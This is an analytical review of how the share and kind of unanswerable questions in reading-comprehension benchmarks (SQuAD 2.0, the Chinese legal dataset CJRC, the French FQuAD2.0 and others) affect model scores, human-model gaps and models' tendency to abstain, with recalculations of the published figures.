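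The human score on SQuAD 1.1 came from a single answer to each question, while the score on SQuAD 2.0 came from a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that the single-answer method probably underestimated human accuracy. If so, the gap on SQuAD 1.1 was wider than 5.4 points, and it grew by less than 17.8 points on SQuAD 2.0.

### What the share can explain

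Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded from these results that SQuAD 2.0 was much harder for existing models. They did not claim that the share of unanswerable questions was the cause. The comparison could not have shown this, because it included only two shares, zero and 49%, and other conditions also differed between them.

It does show that a gap this wide required a substantial share. A model can always answer every question, in which case it loses points only on the unanswerable ones. With an *A* of 85.8 and the human scores assumed above, the gap for such a model is

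5.4(1 − *u*) + 87.7*u*.

If a tenth of the questions were unanswerable, the gap between the model and human readers could not exceed 13.6 points, however deceptive those questions were. The gap can reach 23.2 points only if at least 22% are unanswerable. The actual share is 49%. At that share, always abstaining scores 48.9, which is better than always answering but leaves a gap of 40.6 points. DocQA + ELMo closed 17.4 of those points, leaving 23.2.

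The size of the gap depends partly on how well the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions with automatically generated ones in roughly the same proportion, DocQA + ELMo scored at least 83.0 F1 on the development articles, compared with 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. Making about half the questions unanswerable was therefore not enough by itself to lower the model's score that much.

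## What happens when the share is changed in one split and not in another?

When Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) added unanswerable questions to only the development and test sets of CJRC, a dataset of Chinese court judgments, the gap between people and BERT grew from 9.8 to 15.2 F1 points. Adding some to only the training set made almost no difference. They tested the two changes separately and then together, whereas SQuAD 2.0 had changed all three splits at once. By calculation from their published averages, the larger share of unanswerable test questions accounts for about 2.2 points of the 5.4-point increase. The rest arose because the new unanswerable questions were easier for people and harder for BERT than the old ones.

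### Questions about court judgments

CJRC stands for Chinese Judicial Reading Comprehension. Its passages describe the facts of cases and come from judgments that China's Supreme People's Court publishes online. Duan and colleagues used 8,000 cases for training and 1,000 each for development and testing, half of them civil and half criminal. Law experts wrote four or five questions with answers for each case. Annotators then added two more answers to every development and test question, for a total of three.

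In one civil case, a man named Su parked his car at a housing complex and found it gone the next day. The answer to "How much did the insurance company pay Su?" is a span, "226,799 yuan", and the answer to "Can the above-ground spaces be used only for temporary parking?" is "yes". "Who stole Su's car?" is unanswerable because the police had not solved the case. Yes/no questions count as answerable here, and a model answers them by choosing a "yes" or "no" marker that the researchers attach to the passage. F1 on spans counts shared characters instead of words.

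Duan and colleagues first tried to make the test harder by including types of case that did not occur in the training set, but BERT scored 81.9 on these and 82.5 on the familiar types. On the development set, it did better on the unfamiliar types. They dropped the division between familiar and unfamiliar types. They had also noticed that models did worst on unanswerable questions, so they added more of them to the development and test sets "to increase the difficulty of the dataset".

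These are the F1 scores on the original test set, before the additions:

| Type of question | People | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 92.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| Answer is "yes" | 96.9 | 93.4 | 83.7 |
| Answer is "no" | 95.0 | 71.8 | 46.3 |
| Unanswerable | 90.4 | 67.1 | 12.2 |

People outscored BERT by 23.3 points on the unanswerable questions and by about 9 on the rest combined. The overall gap is a weighted average of these two gaps, so a larger share of unanswerable questions was bound to widen it, even if the new questions were no harder than the old ones.

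### The two-by-two experiment

Duan and colleagues trained BERT and BiDAF on two training sets, one with the original number of unanswerable questions and one with more. They tested the models on the original test set and on the enlarged one. The development set always changed together with the test set. The four combinations gave these test scores:

| Where the builders added unanswerable questions | People | BERT | BERT's gap | BiDAF | BiDAF's gap |
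|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92.6 | 82.8 | 9.8 | 73.4 | 19.2 |
| Training set only | 92.6 | 83.3 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 19.3 |
| Development and test sets only | 93.8 | 78.6 | 15.2 | 61.9 | 31.9 |
| All three | 93.8 | 80.1 | 13.7 | 61.6 | 32.2 |

Duan and colleagues adopted the version in the third row as CJRC. Compared with the version with no additions, BERT's score is 4.2 points lower, BiDAF's is 11.5 points lower, and the human score is 1.2 points higher. The gap between BiDAF and human readers is therefore 12.7 points wider.

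Results were much the same on the development set. BERT's gap there was 7.8 points with no additions, 7.4 with additions to the training set, 13.0 with additions to the development and test sets, and 11.7 with additions to all three.

This design is better than comparing SQuAD 1.1 with SQuAD 2.0 because the original test questions stayed in the test set, the same annotation project supplied the human scores, and the same two kinds of model appear in every row. However, the share may not be the only thing that changed, since the new unanswerable questions may have differed from the old ones. Duan and colleagues do not describe how the new questions were written or report separate scores for them.

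### What the added questions contributed

Enlarging the test set raised the share of unanswerable questions from 5.3% to 21.0%. The original set had 263 unanswerable questions, 186 about civil cases and 77 about criminal cases. The enlarged set has 1,262 among 6,000 questions. The builders therefore added 999 unanswerable questions, almost exactly one per case, to about 5,001 existing questions.

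People averaged 92.6 on the original 5,001 questions and 93.8 on all 6,000. Their average on the 999 new ones must then have been

(6,000 × 93.8 − 5,001 × 92.6) / 999 ≈ 99.8.

The same calculation gives 57.6 for BERT and 4.3 for BiDAF. The published averages are rounded to one decimal place, so each result could be off by about half a point.

| Test questions | Number | People | BERT | Gap | BiDAF | Gap |
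|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 4,738 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 9.1 | 76.8 | 15.9 |
| Original unanswerable | 263 | 90.4 | 67.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 | 78.2 |
| Added unanswerable | 999 | 99.8 | 57.6 | 42.2 | 4.3 | 95.5 |

The second row contains published scores, and the first and third are calculations. BERT's gap is almost twice as wide on the added unanswerable questions as on the original ones.

Suppose that the 999 new questions had been like the old unanswerable ones, so that people scored 90.4 on them and BERT 67.1. The overall gap would have been

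(5,001 × 9.8 + 999 × 23.3) / 6,000 ≈ 12.0.

The larger share would thus have widened the gap between BERT and human readers by 2.2 points. The other 3.2 points come from the difference between the new questions and the old. About half of that is because people scored higher on the new questions, and the rest is because BERT scored lower.

| Source of the wider gap, in points | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
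| Larger share of unanswerable questions | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| People scored higher on the new questions than on the old | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The model scored lower on the new questions than on the old | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 5.4 | 12.7 |

For BiDAF, the larger share accounts for more than three quarters of the growth. BiDAF hardly ever abstained, so it lost a full point on almost every unanswerable question, and the kind of question made little difference. BERT often identified unanswerable questions correctly, so its result depended more on which questions the builders chose.

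The effects of the share and the kind of question cannot be fully separated. If the builders had added 100 of the new questions instead of 999, the difference in kind would have widened BERT's gap by 0.4 points instead of 3.2.

BERT's lower scores on the added questions were mostly in the criminal cases. The same calculation for each half of the test set gives BERT about 65 on the added civil questions, close to its 67.7 on the original ones. On the added criminal questions it scored about 51, compared with 65.6 on the originals. The criminal comparison is rough because there were only 77 original questions.

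All of this assumes that the builders left the original 5,001 questions unchanged. The published scores by type support this, because weighting them by the number of questions of each type reproduces all three original averages to within 0.1 points. The development set is also consistent with this. If the builders added 500 civil and 500 criminal questions there too, people scored 99.7 on the added questions and BERT scored 60.7, compared with 90.8 and 68.0 on the original unanswerable ones.

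The calculation also assumes that BERT gave the same responses to the original questions in the first and third rows of the experiment. This assumption is harder to check because, although the training data were the same, Duan and colleagues do not say whether they used the same trained model or reset its no-answer threshold. If BERT's average on the original questions differed by one point between the two rows, its implied score on the new questions would be off by five points, a problem the human figures do not have.

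### Does the test share matter more than the training share?

Duan and colleagues concluded that raising the share of unanswerable questions in the development and test sets was a more effective way to make the dataset harder than lowering their number in the training set. They found that the first change widened the gap between BERT and human readers by 5.4 points, while the second widened it by 1.5 points, from 13.7 to 15.2.

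But the share of unanswerable questions in the training set rose by only 1.6 percentage points, from 3.1% to 4.8%, a tenth of the increase in the test set. The training set gained just 667 of these questions, all about civil cases. For each percentage point of increase in the share, the test change widened BERT's gap by about 0.3 points, while the training change moved it by about 0.3 points on the original test set and 0.9 on the enlarged one. These rates would not hold for larger changes, but they are not evidence that the training share matters less than the test share.

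The size of the training change has to be inferred because the paper's table of dataset statistics is inconsistent. The table lists 617 unanswerable training questions for civil cases and 617 for criminal cases, but gives a total of 1,901 instead of 1,234. For all training questions, it lists 19,333 civil and 20,000 criminal, but gives a total of 40,000 instead of 39,333. Both totals are too high by 667. Elsewhere the paper gives 1,284 unanswerable civil questions for the enlarged training set, which is 617 plus 667. The totals therefore seem to describe the enlarged training set, while the civil column describes the original one.

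That small addition was concentrated in civil questions, and BERT improved more on those than on criminal ones. With 1,284 unanswerable civil questions in training instead of 617, its score on the 186 original unanswerable civil test questions rose from 67.7 to 77.3. Its score on the 77 unanswerable criminal questions rose from 65.6 to 67.1, a gain of about one question.

The improvement barely shows in the overall score on the original test set because few of its questions were unanswerable. Across both kinds of case, BERT gained about 7.2 points on questions that made up 5.3% of the test, which implies an overall gain of 0.4 points, close to the measured 0.5. On the enlarged test set, where 21% of questions were unanswerable, the same training change was worth 1.5 points. The effect of the training share therefore depends on the test share, and which of the two matters more depends on the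 values of both.

Also, the extra training questions may not have produced the whole gain. BERT's score on civil questions with the answer "no" rose by almost as much, from 72.9 to 81.6, although the number of such questions in training stayed at 1,058. Training on unanswerable questions may have helped BERT distinguish "no" from "the passage does not say", or the second training run may have turned out better by chance.

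Duan and colleagues report one result for each combination, so they don't show how much scores vary between runs. In *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) trained BERT ten times on a smaller selection of CJRC questions. The best run scored 75.2 F1 and the average was 74.3. Chance can therefore produce a difference of 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.5-point gain from changing only the training set. The 1.5-point gain on the enlarged test set is larger, but not by enough to be certain from a single pair of runs. The 5.4-point effect of the test additions is well beyond this variation.

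BiDAF did not benefit from the extra training questions, and Duan and colleagues inferred that it cannot handle unanswerable questions effectively. Results on SQuAD 2.0 suggest that it may instead have had too few examples to learn from. BNA, a version of BiDAF, abstained on at least about 46% of the unanswerable questions there, by the same calculation used for DocQA + ELMo. A third of BNA's training questions were unanswerable, compared with 3% to 5% in CJRC, though the two datasets also differ in language and in the kind of question. The learning curves for the French dataset FQuAD2.0 are a better guide to how many unanswerable questions a model needs.

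Prior shift could have hurt BERT as well. The share of unanswerable questions rose from 3.1% in training to 21.0% in testing, which multiplies the odds that a question is unanswerable by about eight. In SQuAD 2.0 the odds only doubled. With a shift this large, an estimate of 20% that was calibrated on the training data would have to be raised to 67% for the test data. Duan and colleagues do not report the threshold they used, so adjusting it might have closed some of the 15.2-point gap without retraining.

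Duan and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions are hard in themselves and not merely rare. Their evidence is that unanswerable questions outnumbered questions with the answer "no" by 617 to 485 in the criminal half of the training set, yet BERT scored lower on them (65.6 against 69.7). On a test with 77 questions of one type and 67 of the other, that difference comes to about three questions, which is too few to support the conclusion. The civil cases show a similar difference after the training additions (77.3 against 81.6), but it also amounts to only about eight questions.

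### The human score

For each question, Duan and colleagues scored each of the three human answers against the other two, kept the better match, and averaged the three results. They also scored models against two human answers at a time, so that people did not face a stricter test than the models. Unlike the human score on SQuAD 2.0, their human score does not combine several people's answers by majority vote.

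The human score, however, measures agreement, not correctness. If all three people abstain on a question, the score is 100, even if they all missed an answer in the passage. If two abstain and the third copies a span, the score is 67, because only the two who abstained match anyone else. As on SQuAD, spans allow more small disagreements than abstentions do.

One of the three answers also came from the person who wrote the question. Someone who deliberately writes a question that the passage does not answer can abstain without searching for an answer, and will be correct unless the question is faulty. If the same procedure applied to the added questions, at least a third of the human result on them did not test reading.

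The scores suggest that people approached the two groups of questions differently. If every disagreement was two against one, the human score of 90.4 on the original unanswerable questions means that people disagreed about 29% of them. The score of 99.8 on the added questions means that they disagreed about fewer than 1%, or at most about 2% allowing for rounding. The added questions may have been much more obviously unanswerable, at least to a law expert, but that explanation is less convincing on its own because BERT did worse on them than on the original ones.

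Another possibility is that the annotators knew, or could guess, which questions were supposed to have no answer. The builders added about one such question to each case, so an annotator who noticed the pattern would have known to look for it. The builders may even have entered "unanswerable" for all three annotators without asking each to read the passage. The paper does not give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

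The effect on the gap is moderate. If people had scored 90.4 on the added questions, as they did on the original unanswerable ones, their overall score would have been 92.2 and their lead over BERT would have been 13.6 points instead of 15.2.

### Later results on CJRC

Later models did better on CJRC, but the published scores come from different selections of its questions and include no new human scores. CJRC supplied the data for a reading-comprehension contest in the Chinese AI and Law Challenge (CAIL). Cui and colleagues used about 10,000 of the training questions and their own unreleased development and test sets, which differed from the contest's official sets. *Revisiting Pre-Trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* (2020) used sets of the same size and lists the same BERT result. *ChineseBERT* (2021) used about 39,000 training and 6,000 test questions, which matches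 the sizes Duan and colleagues reported.

*Lawformer* (2021), which introduced a language model for long legal documents, used the version of CJRC from the 2020 contest. That version has 9,532 questions, of which 948 (9.9%) are unanswerable. Models also had to identify the sentences that supported each answer, but the scores below are for the answers alone.

| Source | BERT's F1 | Best model's F1 | Improvement |
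|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 75.2 | 82.2 | 7.0 |
| *Revisiting Pre-Trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* | 75.2 | 82.5 | 7.3 |
| *ChineseBERT* | 73.0 | 78.3 | 5.3 |
| *Lawformer* | 66.5 | 70.0 | 3.5 |

The first two rows show the best of ten runs. In the second, the best model averaged 81.1 over its ten runs.

Subtracting these scores from the human score of 93.8 would be misleading. The best model in *ChineseBERT* scored 78.3 and the BERT variant only 73.0, but Duan and colleagues had reported 78.6 for ordinary BERT two years earlier, so the two evaluations must have differed in more than the model. The improvement within each paper is a safer guide. If a gain of 5.3 to 7.3 points had carried over to the original evaluation, the gap would have fallen from 15.2 points to between 8 and 10 by 2021.

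A lower share of unanswerable questions does not always mean a higher score. In the 2020 contest data, the share was less than half that of the 2019 test set, but BERT scored 12 points lower, probably partly because the dataset was much smaller.

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 large language models on 20 tasks in Chinese law. Its reading-comprehension task used data from the 2019 contest but removed the yes/no and unanswerable questions, which brought the unanswerable share back to zero. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) still presents LawBench as a notable test of legal ability, although a model can do well on its reading-comprehension task without ever abstaining.

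## How does the share in the training data change what models learn?

Models trained on a larger share of unanswerable questions abstain more often, including on questions they could have answered. They may also get better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but most experiments do not separate this improvement from a greater tendency to abstain. CJRC's training set gained too few unanswerable questions to distinguish the two effects. The French dataset FQuAD2.0 allows a better test because its builders trained the same models on increasing numbers of unanswerable questions.

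### FQuAD2.0's training and test shares

*FQuAD2.0* (Heinrich, Viaud and Belblidia, 2022) added 17,765 unanswerable questions to FQuAD1.1, a dataset of about 62,000 answerable questions on French Wikipedia articles. Eighteen students wrote the new questions. For each paragraph, a student saw the existing questions and had up to seven minutes to write at least four unanswerable ones. The students thought of a question that the paragraph answers, then made it unanswerable, for instance by swapping a name or adding a negation. Each student worked on only one split, so that a model could not benefit at test time from learning a particular writer's habits.

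| Split | Answerable | Unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50,741 | 9,481 | 15.7% |
| Development | 5,668 | 4,174 | 42.4% |
| Test | 5,594 | 4,110 | 42.4% |

The students wrote unanswerable questions for only 3,100 of the 14,908 paragraphs. Heinrich and colleagues put disproportionately many of these questions into the development and test sets to measure performance on the new task reliably. With the same share of unanswerable questions as the training set, the test set would have had only about 1,040 of them. Unlike SQuAD 2.0, the new version of FQuAD keeps every article and every answerable question from the original, so scores on the answerable questions are comparable between the two versions.

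For their own experiments, they moved the test set into the training set and evaluated models only on the development set. The enlarged training set contained 13,591 unanswerable questions, 19% of the total.

### How many unanswerable questions does a model need?

Heinrich and colleagues took CamemBERT, a French counterpart of BERT that had already learned from general text, and trained it further on question answering, a step called fine-tuning. They used a large version with 340 million parameters and a base version with 110 million. They trained each version on answerable questions only, then again from the start with 2,500 unanswerable questions added, then with 5,000, and so on up to 13,591.

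The no-answer score treats abstention as a classification problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the fraction of a model's abstentions that are correct, and recall, the fraction of unanswerable questions on which it abstains (the same as *N*). With all 13,591 questions, the large model scored 82.3 and the base model 62.1.

With 5,000 unanswerable questions, about 8% of the training data, the large model reached 88% of its best score and the base model reached 66%. The large model needed 2,500 such questions to do as well as the base model did with 12,500. Both models were still improving at the largest number of unanswerable questions tested, and Heinrich and colleagues concluded that both would benefit from more.

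These curves mix two effects, because each added batch raises both the number and the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. The odds that a question is unanswerable are about eight times higher in the development set than in the training set when training includes 5,000 unanswerable questions, and three times higher when it includes 13,591. Heinrich and colleagues do not report adjusting a no-answer threshold for this difference, so a lower threshold might have produced some of the later improvement without any new questions.

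Adding more unanswerable questions to the training data eventually brings smaller gains. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained a model to turn SQuAD's answerable questions into unanswerable ones and used it to produce 69,090 of them. They trained BERT on these together with the answerable questions, then on the ordinary SQuAD 2.0 training set. F1 rose by 1.9 points for BERT-base and 1.7 for BERT-large. Tripling the number of generated questions added at most another 0.3 points.

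That is compatible with the French curves, since SQuAD 2.0's training set already had more than three times as many human-written unanswerable questions as the French one. The second round of training also brought every model back to data in which one third of the questions were unanswerable. Human raters judged only 65% of a sample of the generated questions to be unanswerable.

### The cost on answerable questions

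Training on unanswerable questions made both French models worse on the answerable ones. The first row below comes from an earlier publication on FQuAD1.1, whose models presumably did not train on the test set. If so, they had about 5,600 fewer answerable questions to learn from than the models trained with unanswerable ones, and the true drop may be slightly larger than the table shows.

| | Large | Base |
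|---|---|---|
| F1 on answerable questions, trained on answerable only | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| F1 on answerable questions, trained on both | 90.1 | 82.5 |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstains (*N*) | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Abstentions that are correct | 93.6% | 82% |
| Answerable questions on which the model abstains (calculated) | 3.7% | 8.1% |

The large model lost 1.7 points and the base model 5.6. Both losses are smaller than the percentage of answerable questions on which the model abstained, probably because it would have answered some of those questions badly.

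The base model failed to recognize half of the unanswerable questions, yet it also abstained on answerable questions twice as often as the large model. Changing its abstention threshold could not have reduced both errors, because it was worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The next table applies different test shares to the same responses.

| Share of unanswerable test questions | Large | Base | Large model's lead |
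|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1 | 82.5 | 7.6 |
| 16% | 87.4 | 77.3 | 10.1 |
| 42% | 83.1 | 68.8 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 81.8 | 66.2 | 15.6 |

If Heinrich and colleagues had given the development set the same share as the original training set, the large model would have scored about four points higher and the base model almost nine. (At 0%, a researcher would switch abstention off, and both models would probably recover most of what they had lost.)

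These results cannot be used to measure the gap between models and human readers, because Heinrich and colleagues did not collect a human score. That would have required several people to respond to each unanswerable question, which they left for later work.

### Which questions the models caught

Heinrich and colleagues sorted 102 of the unanswerable questions in the development set by what made them unanswerable. For each category, they then measured every model's recall, the percentage of questions on which it abstained.

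| Category | Why the passage gives no answer | Questions | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The question contains a negation or an opposite | 22 | 36% | 68% |
| Entity swap | The question has a different name, number or date | 25 | 36% | 86% |
| Ambiguity | A small difference in precision rules out the plausible answer | 18 | 50% | 56% |
| Out of context | The passage never mentions a key concept | 7 | 43% | 71% |
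| Semantic similarity | The passage mentions every concept but not the answer | 30 | 37% | 70% |

In one entity swap, the passage mentions the traditional jade green of the RATP, the Paris transport operator, and the question asks for the traditional colour of the city of Paris. The large model was far better than the base model at such questions, but hardly any better at ambiguous ones. If the percentages refer to this sample, and nearly all of them are consistent with it, the large model identified ten of the 18 ambiguous questions as unanswerable and the base model nine. Each category has so few questions that only the larger differences mean much.

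### The same numbers in French and English

To compare FQuAD2.0 with SQuAD 2.0, Heinrich and colleagues trained CamemBERT-base on 50,000 answerable and 10,000 unanswerable French questions, and RoBERTa-base on the same numbers of English ones. The values of *N* below are calculated from the other scores, assuming the tests used the full development sets.

| | French | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
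| F1 on answerable questions (*A*) | 83.5 | 85.3 | 1.8 |
| F1 on unanswerable questions (*N*) | 42 | 61 | 19 |
| No-answer score | 56.4 | 73.4 | 17.0 |
| Overall F1 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 7.2 |

In their text, Heinrich and colleagues put the English model's lead over the French model at 6.2 points of overall F1, but the scores in their table differ by 7.2. They took the result as a clear sign that FQuAD2.0 is the harder dataset. However, the share of unanswerable questions in the test sets still differed, at 42% in French and 50% in English. If it had been 42% in both, the English model would have scored about 75 and led by nine points.

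The two models also learned from different text before fine-tuning, so the questions may not be the only cause. But a general weakness in the French model doesn't explain the result very well, because that model was almost as good as the English one on answerable questions.

The English result also suggests what more unanswerable training questions can do. Chan and colleagues' RoBERTa model is the same size but was trained on all of SQuAD 2.0, which has four times as many unanswerable questions and twice the share (33% instead of 17%). It scored about 20 points higher on the unanswerable development questions than the model trained on 10,000 unanswerable questions, and one point lower on the answerable ones. The training settings and the number of answerable questions also differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

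The kind of unanswerable questions in the training data can matter more than their share. Heinrich and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model, on SQuAD 2.0 alone and tested it in French. By calculation, it abstained on about 54% of the unanswerable questions. When they added the French training data, that figure rose to about 75%, and F1 on the answerable questions barely changed. The share of unanswerable questions in the training set had fallen from 33% to about 28%.

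### Changing the mix at a fixed size

Developers can change a dataset's share of unanswerable examples before training a model on it. Natural Questions, for example, pairs real Google searches with whole Wikipedia articles. A BERT model can read only part of an article at a time, and most parts do not contain the answer. Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, therefore discarded most of the parts without an answer to balance the training set. Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues (2019), in *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering*, report that their predecessors kept only 2% of these parts. Pan's team found that its own early models were overconfident on unanswerable questions, so it kept these parts at different rates for answerable and unanswerable questions.

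*Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering* (Pavlović, 2023) directly compared three shares of unanswerable training examples. The experiment used Reddit comments in SQuAD 2.0's format, with questions such as what in a comment points towards extroversion. A program chose the reference answers by looking for sentences similar to known descriptions of each trait. Pavlović started from Chan and colleagues' RoBERTa model, already trained on SQuAD 2.0, and replaced a fixed fraction of the new training examples with unanswerable ones.

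Of the validation questions, 73% were unanswerable. The last two columns reweight the results to other test shares.

| Training share | *A* | *N* | Overall F1 at 73% | At 50% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| 33% | 83.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| 66% | 72.1 | 92.8 | 87.3 | 82.4 | 76.2 |

On Pavlović's own validation set, the model with the highest share of unanswerable questions in its training data scored best. But the model trained with 66% unanswerable questions beats the one trained with 33% only if more than about 54% of the test questions are unanswerable. Pavlović recognised this problem and preferred the 33% model.

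Raising the share of unanswerable questions from 33% to 66% increased *N* by ten points and lowered *A* by almost twelve, as one would expect if the model had become more likely to abstain. Raising it from 20% to 33% increased both, which looks like real learning. However, Pavlović ran each experiment only once and could not explain why the score on answerable questions rose when the model was trained on fewer of them.

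The drop in score on answerable questions was much larger for a small Slovene model. Logar and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Unified Question Answering in Slovene*, trained a 60-million-parameter model that writes its answers instead of selecting a span. They trained it on five datasets, including a translation of SQuAD 2.0, and about a third of the training examples were unanswerable. The model scored 50.4 F1 on the answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, compared with 63.7 for a version trained without any unanswerable questions.

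The first version wrongly abstained on 13% of the answerable questions. If it would otherwise have averaged 63.7 on them, those abstentions account for about eight of the 13 points it lost, and worse answers account for the other five. By contrast, Tran and colleagues' BERT model lost nothing once they forced it to answer. Logar and Robnik-Šikonja also tried teaching the model to answer first and adding the unanswerable questions afterwards, but its score on answerable questions still fell, to 51.5.

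An English model of similar size made the opposite mistake. It scored 84.5 on answerable questions and 7.8 on unanswerable ones, and it never declined to answer an answerable question. Logar and Robnik-Šikonja thought this was probably because unanswerable questions made up a smaller share of its training data.

### Teaching language models to abstain

Recent experiments with larger language models show a similar trade-off. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the widest range of shares in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using mathematics problems instead of passages. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model produces responses and a program rewards the good ones. Shi and colleagues first showed that rewarding only correct solutions makes models less willing to say "I don't know". They then replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 training problems with versions in which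 another language model had removed some necessary information or made it vague, and rewarded models for abstaining on those.

The figures below are approximate averages over three sets of unanswerable questions and five sets of answerable ones.

| Model | Abstains correctly, 0% in training | 10% | 50% | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 55% at a share of 0%, 45% at 50% |
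| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | 50–53% at every share |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | 98% | 36% at a share of 0%, 25% at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 95% | 49% at its best, 43% at a share of 50% |

Training data with 10% unanswerable questions was enough for the three larger models to learn to abstain. The smallest model needed 30%, and with that share it abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable questions. The smaller of the two French models had also needed more examples than the larger one.

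Training on mathematics carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of these factual questions. But all of the answerable test problems were mathematical, so Shi and colleagues cannot rule out that the model had also begun to decline factual questions it could have answered.

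*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking assistant that answers questions from retrieved passages. The team varied the share of unanswerable examples in the training data from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points, and found 22% best. Above 26%, the model declined too many questions that the passages did answer. They do not give the scores for each share, and their published counts, 17,795 unanswerable examples out of 98,648, come to 18% instead of 22%.

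Katerenchuk and colleagues' results also show that the order of training can matter as much as the overall share. When they trained on all the data at once, the model declined to answer 46.5% of 258 test questions, and only 39% of those refusals were correct. They then trained a model in two stages and kept the unanswerable examples for the second, where those examples made up nearly half of the data. This model declined 13.2% of the questions, and 56% of its refusals were correct. It declined far fewer answerable questions, but by these figures it also correctly declined only about 19 unanswerable ones, compared with about 47 for the model trained on everything at once.

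Training a model on data in which half the questions are unanswerable need not make it abstain on many answerable ones. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) fine-tuned language models on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, half of them unanswerable, and must have left out about half of the answerable training questions to get that balance. On 10,000 development questions, Llama 3 8B answered 51.1% of the unanswerable ones before fine-tuning and 11.9% afterwards. After fine-tuning, it failed to match a reference answer on only 6.2% of the answerable questions, so it cannot have abstained on more than that. The same limit for another model, gpt-oss-20b, is 19.1%, so that model could have wrongly abstained much more often. Sekharan and colleagues tested only one share, so another might have worked better.

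The content of the unanswerable examples also affects what a model learns. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 examples fixed and changed only their passages. They trained small classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a passage answers a question. The unanswerable examples kept their real passages in one version and had blank passages in the other.

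Both versions were then calibrated in the same way on real passages. Given a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked them correctly 94.7% of the time if it had trained on real passages and 92.3% if it had trained on blank ones. Moving a threshold cannot produce this difference, because it does not change the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers to decide which of the model's answers to keep, F1 was four points higher with the classifier trained on real passages. For a second model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the gain was 1.9 points.

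## Does the share matter more than the kind of unanswerable question?

A larger share of unanswerable questions can widen or narrow the gap between models and human readers, depending on the kind of question. In a control experiment, Rajpurkar and colleagues kept the share at about half and changed only how the unanswerable questions were made. Their best model's score ranged from 67.6 to 89.6 F1. With the easiest kind, it did better than on SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions.

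### Three kinds of question at the same share

The first kind consists of questions written for other paragraphs. Clark and Gardner's method pairs an existing SQuAD question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen because it shares words with the question. "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?" might be paired with a paragraph about how species are listed as endangered. An article has few paragraphs to choose from, so the best match is often about something else and may contain nothing that could pass for an answer.

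For the second kind, a program by Jia and Liang keeps the paragraph and edits the question. It replaces names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their antonyms. An edited question might be "What did the 1938 treaty prohibit?" The question stays on topic, and the paragraph still contains the original answer, which a model may give by mistake. But the program makes only a few types of edit, so a model trained on thousands of them can probably learn to look for the one word that doesn't fit the paragraph.

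Crowdworkers wrote the third kind, the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three models on each kind in turn and tested them on the same development articles and answerable questions.

| Unanswerable questions | BNA | DocQA | DocQA + ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from other paragraphs | 76.6 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| Edited by rule | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| Written by people | 62.6 | 64.8 | 67.6 |

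If DocQA + ELMo scored no higher on the answerable questions than the 85.8 it got on SQuAD 1.1, it must have abstained on at least 80% of the borrowed questions and 93% of the rule-edited ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 49% for the written questions.

Nobody measured how well people do on the borrowed and rule-edited questions, but two assumptions give a range for the gap. If people scored 89.0 with either kind, as they did on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, they would lead the best model by 6.0 points with borrowed questions and trail it by 0.6 with rule-edited ones. If they abstained correctly every time and scored 91.2 on the answerable questions, as on SQuAD 1.1, they would lead by 12.6 and 6.0 points respectively. The measured gap with written questions was 21.4 points. On SQuAD 1.1 it was 5.4, so by these estimates, making half of the questions unanswerable by rule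 would have widened the gap little, if at all.

This experiment changed the training questions along with the test questions, so it compares how well models learn to recognise each kind. A model trained on other data might find the three kinds difficult in a different order. The result still agrees with CJRC, where more than half of the growth in BERT's gap came from the different kind of question the builders added.

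### Plausible answers as distractors

Rajpurkar and colleagues required every written question to be relevant to its paragraph and the paragraph to contain a plausible answer. Without a plausible answer, a model asked which company was founded in 1992 can abstain just by noticing that the paragraph mentions no company.

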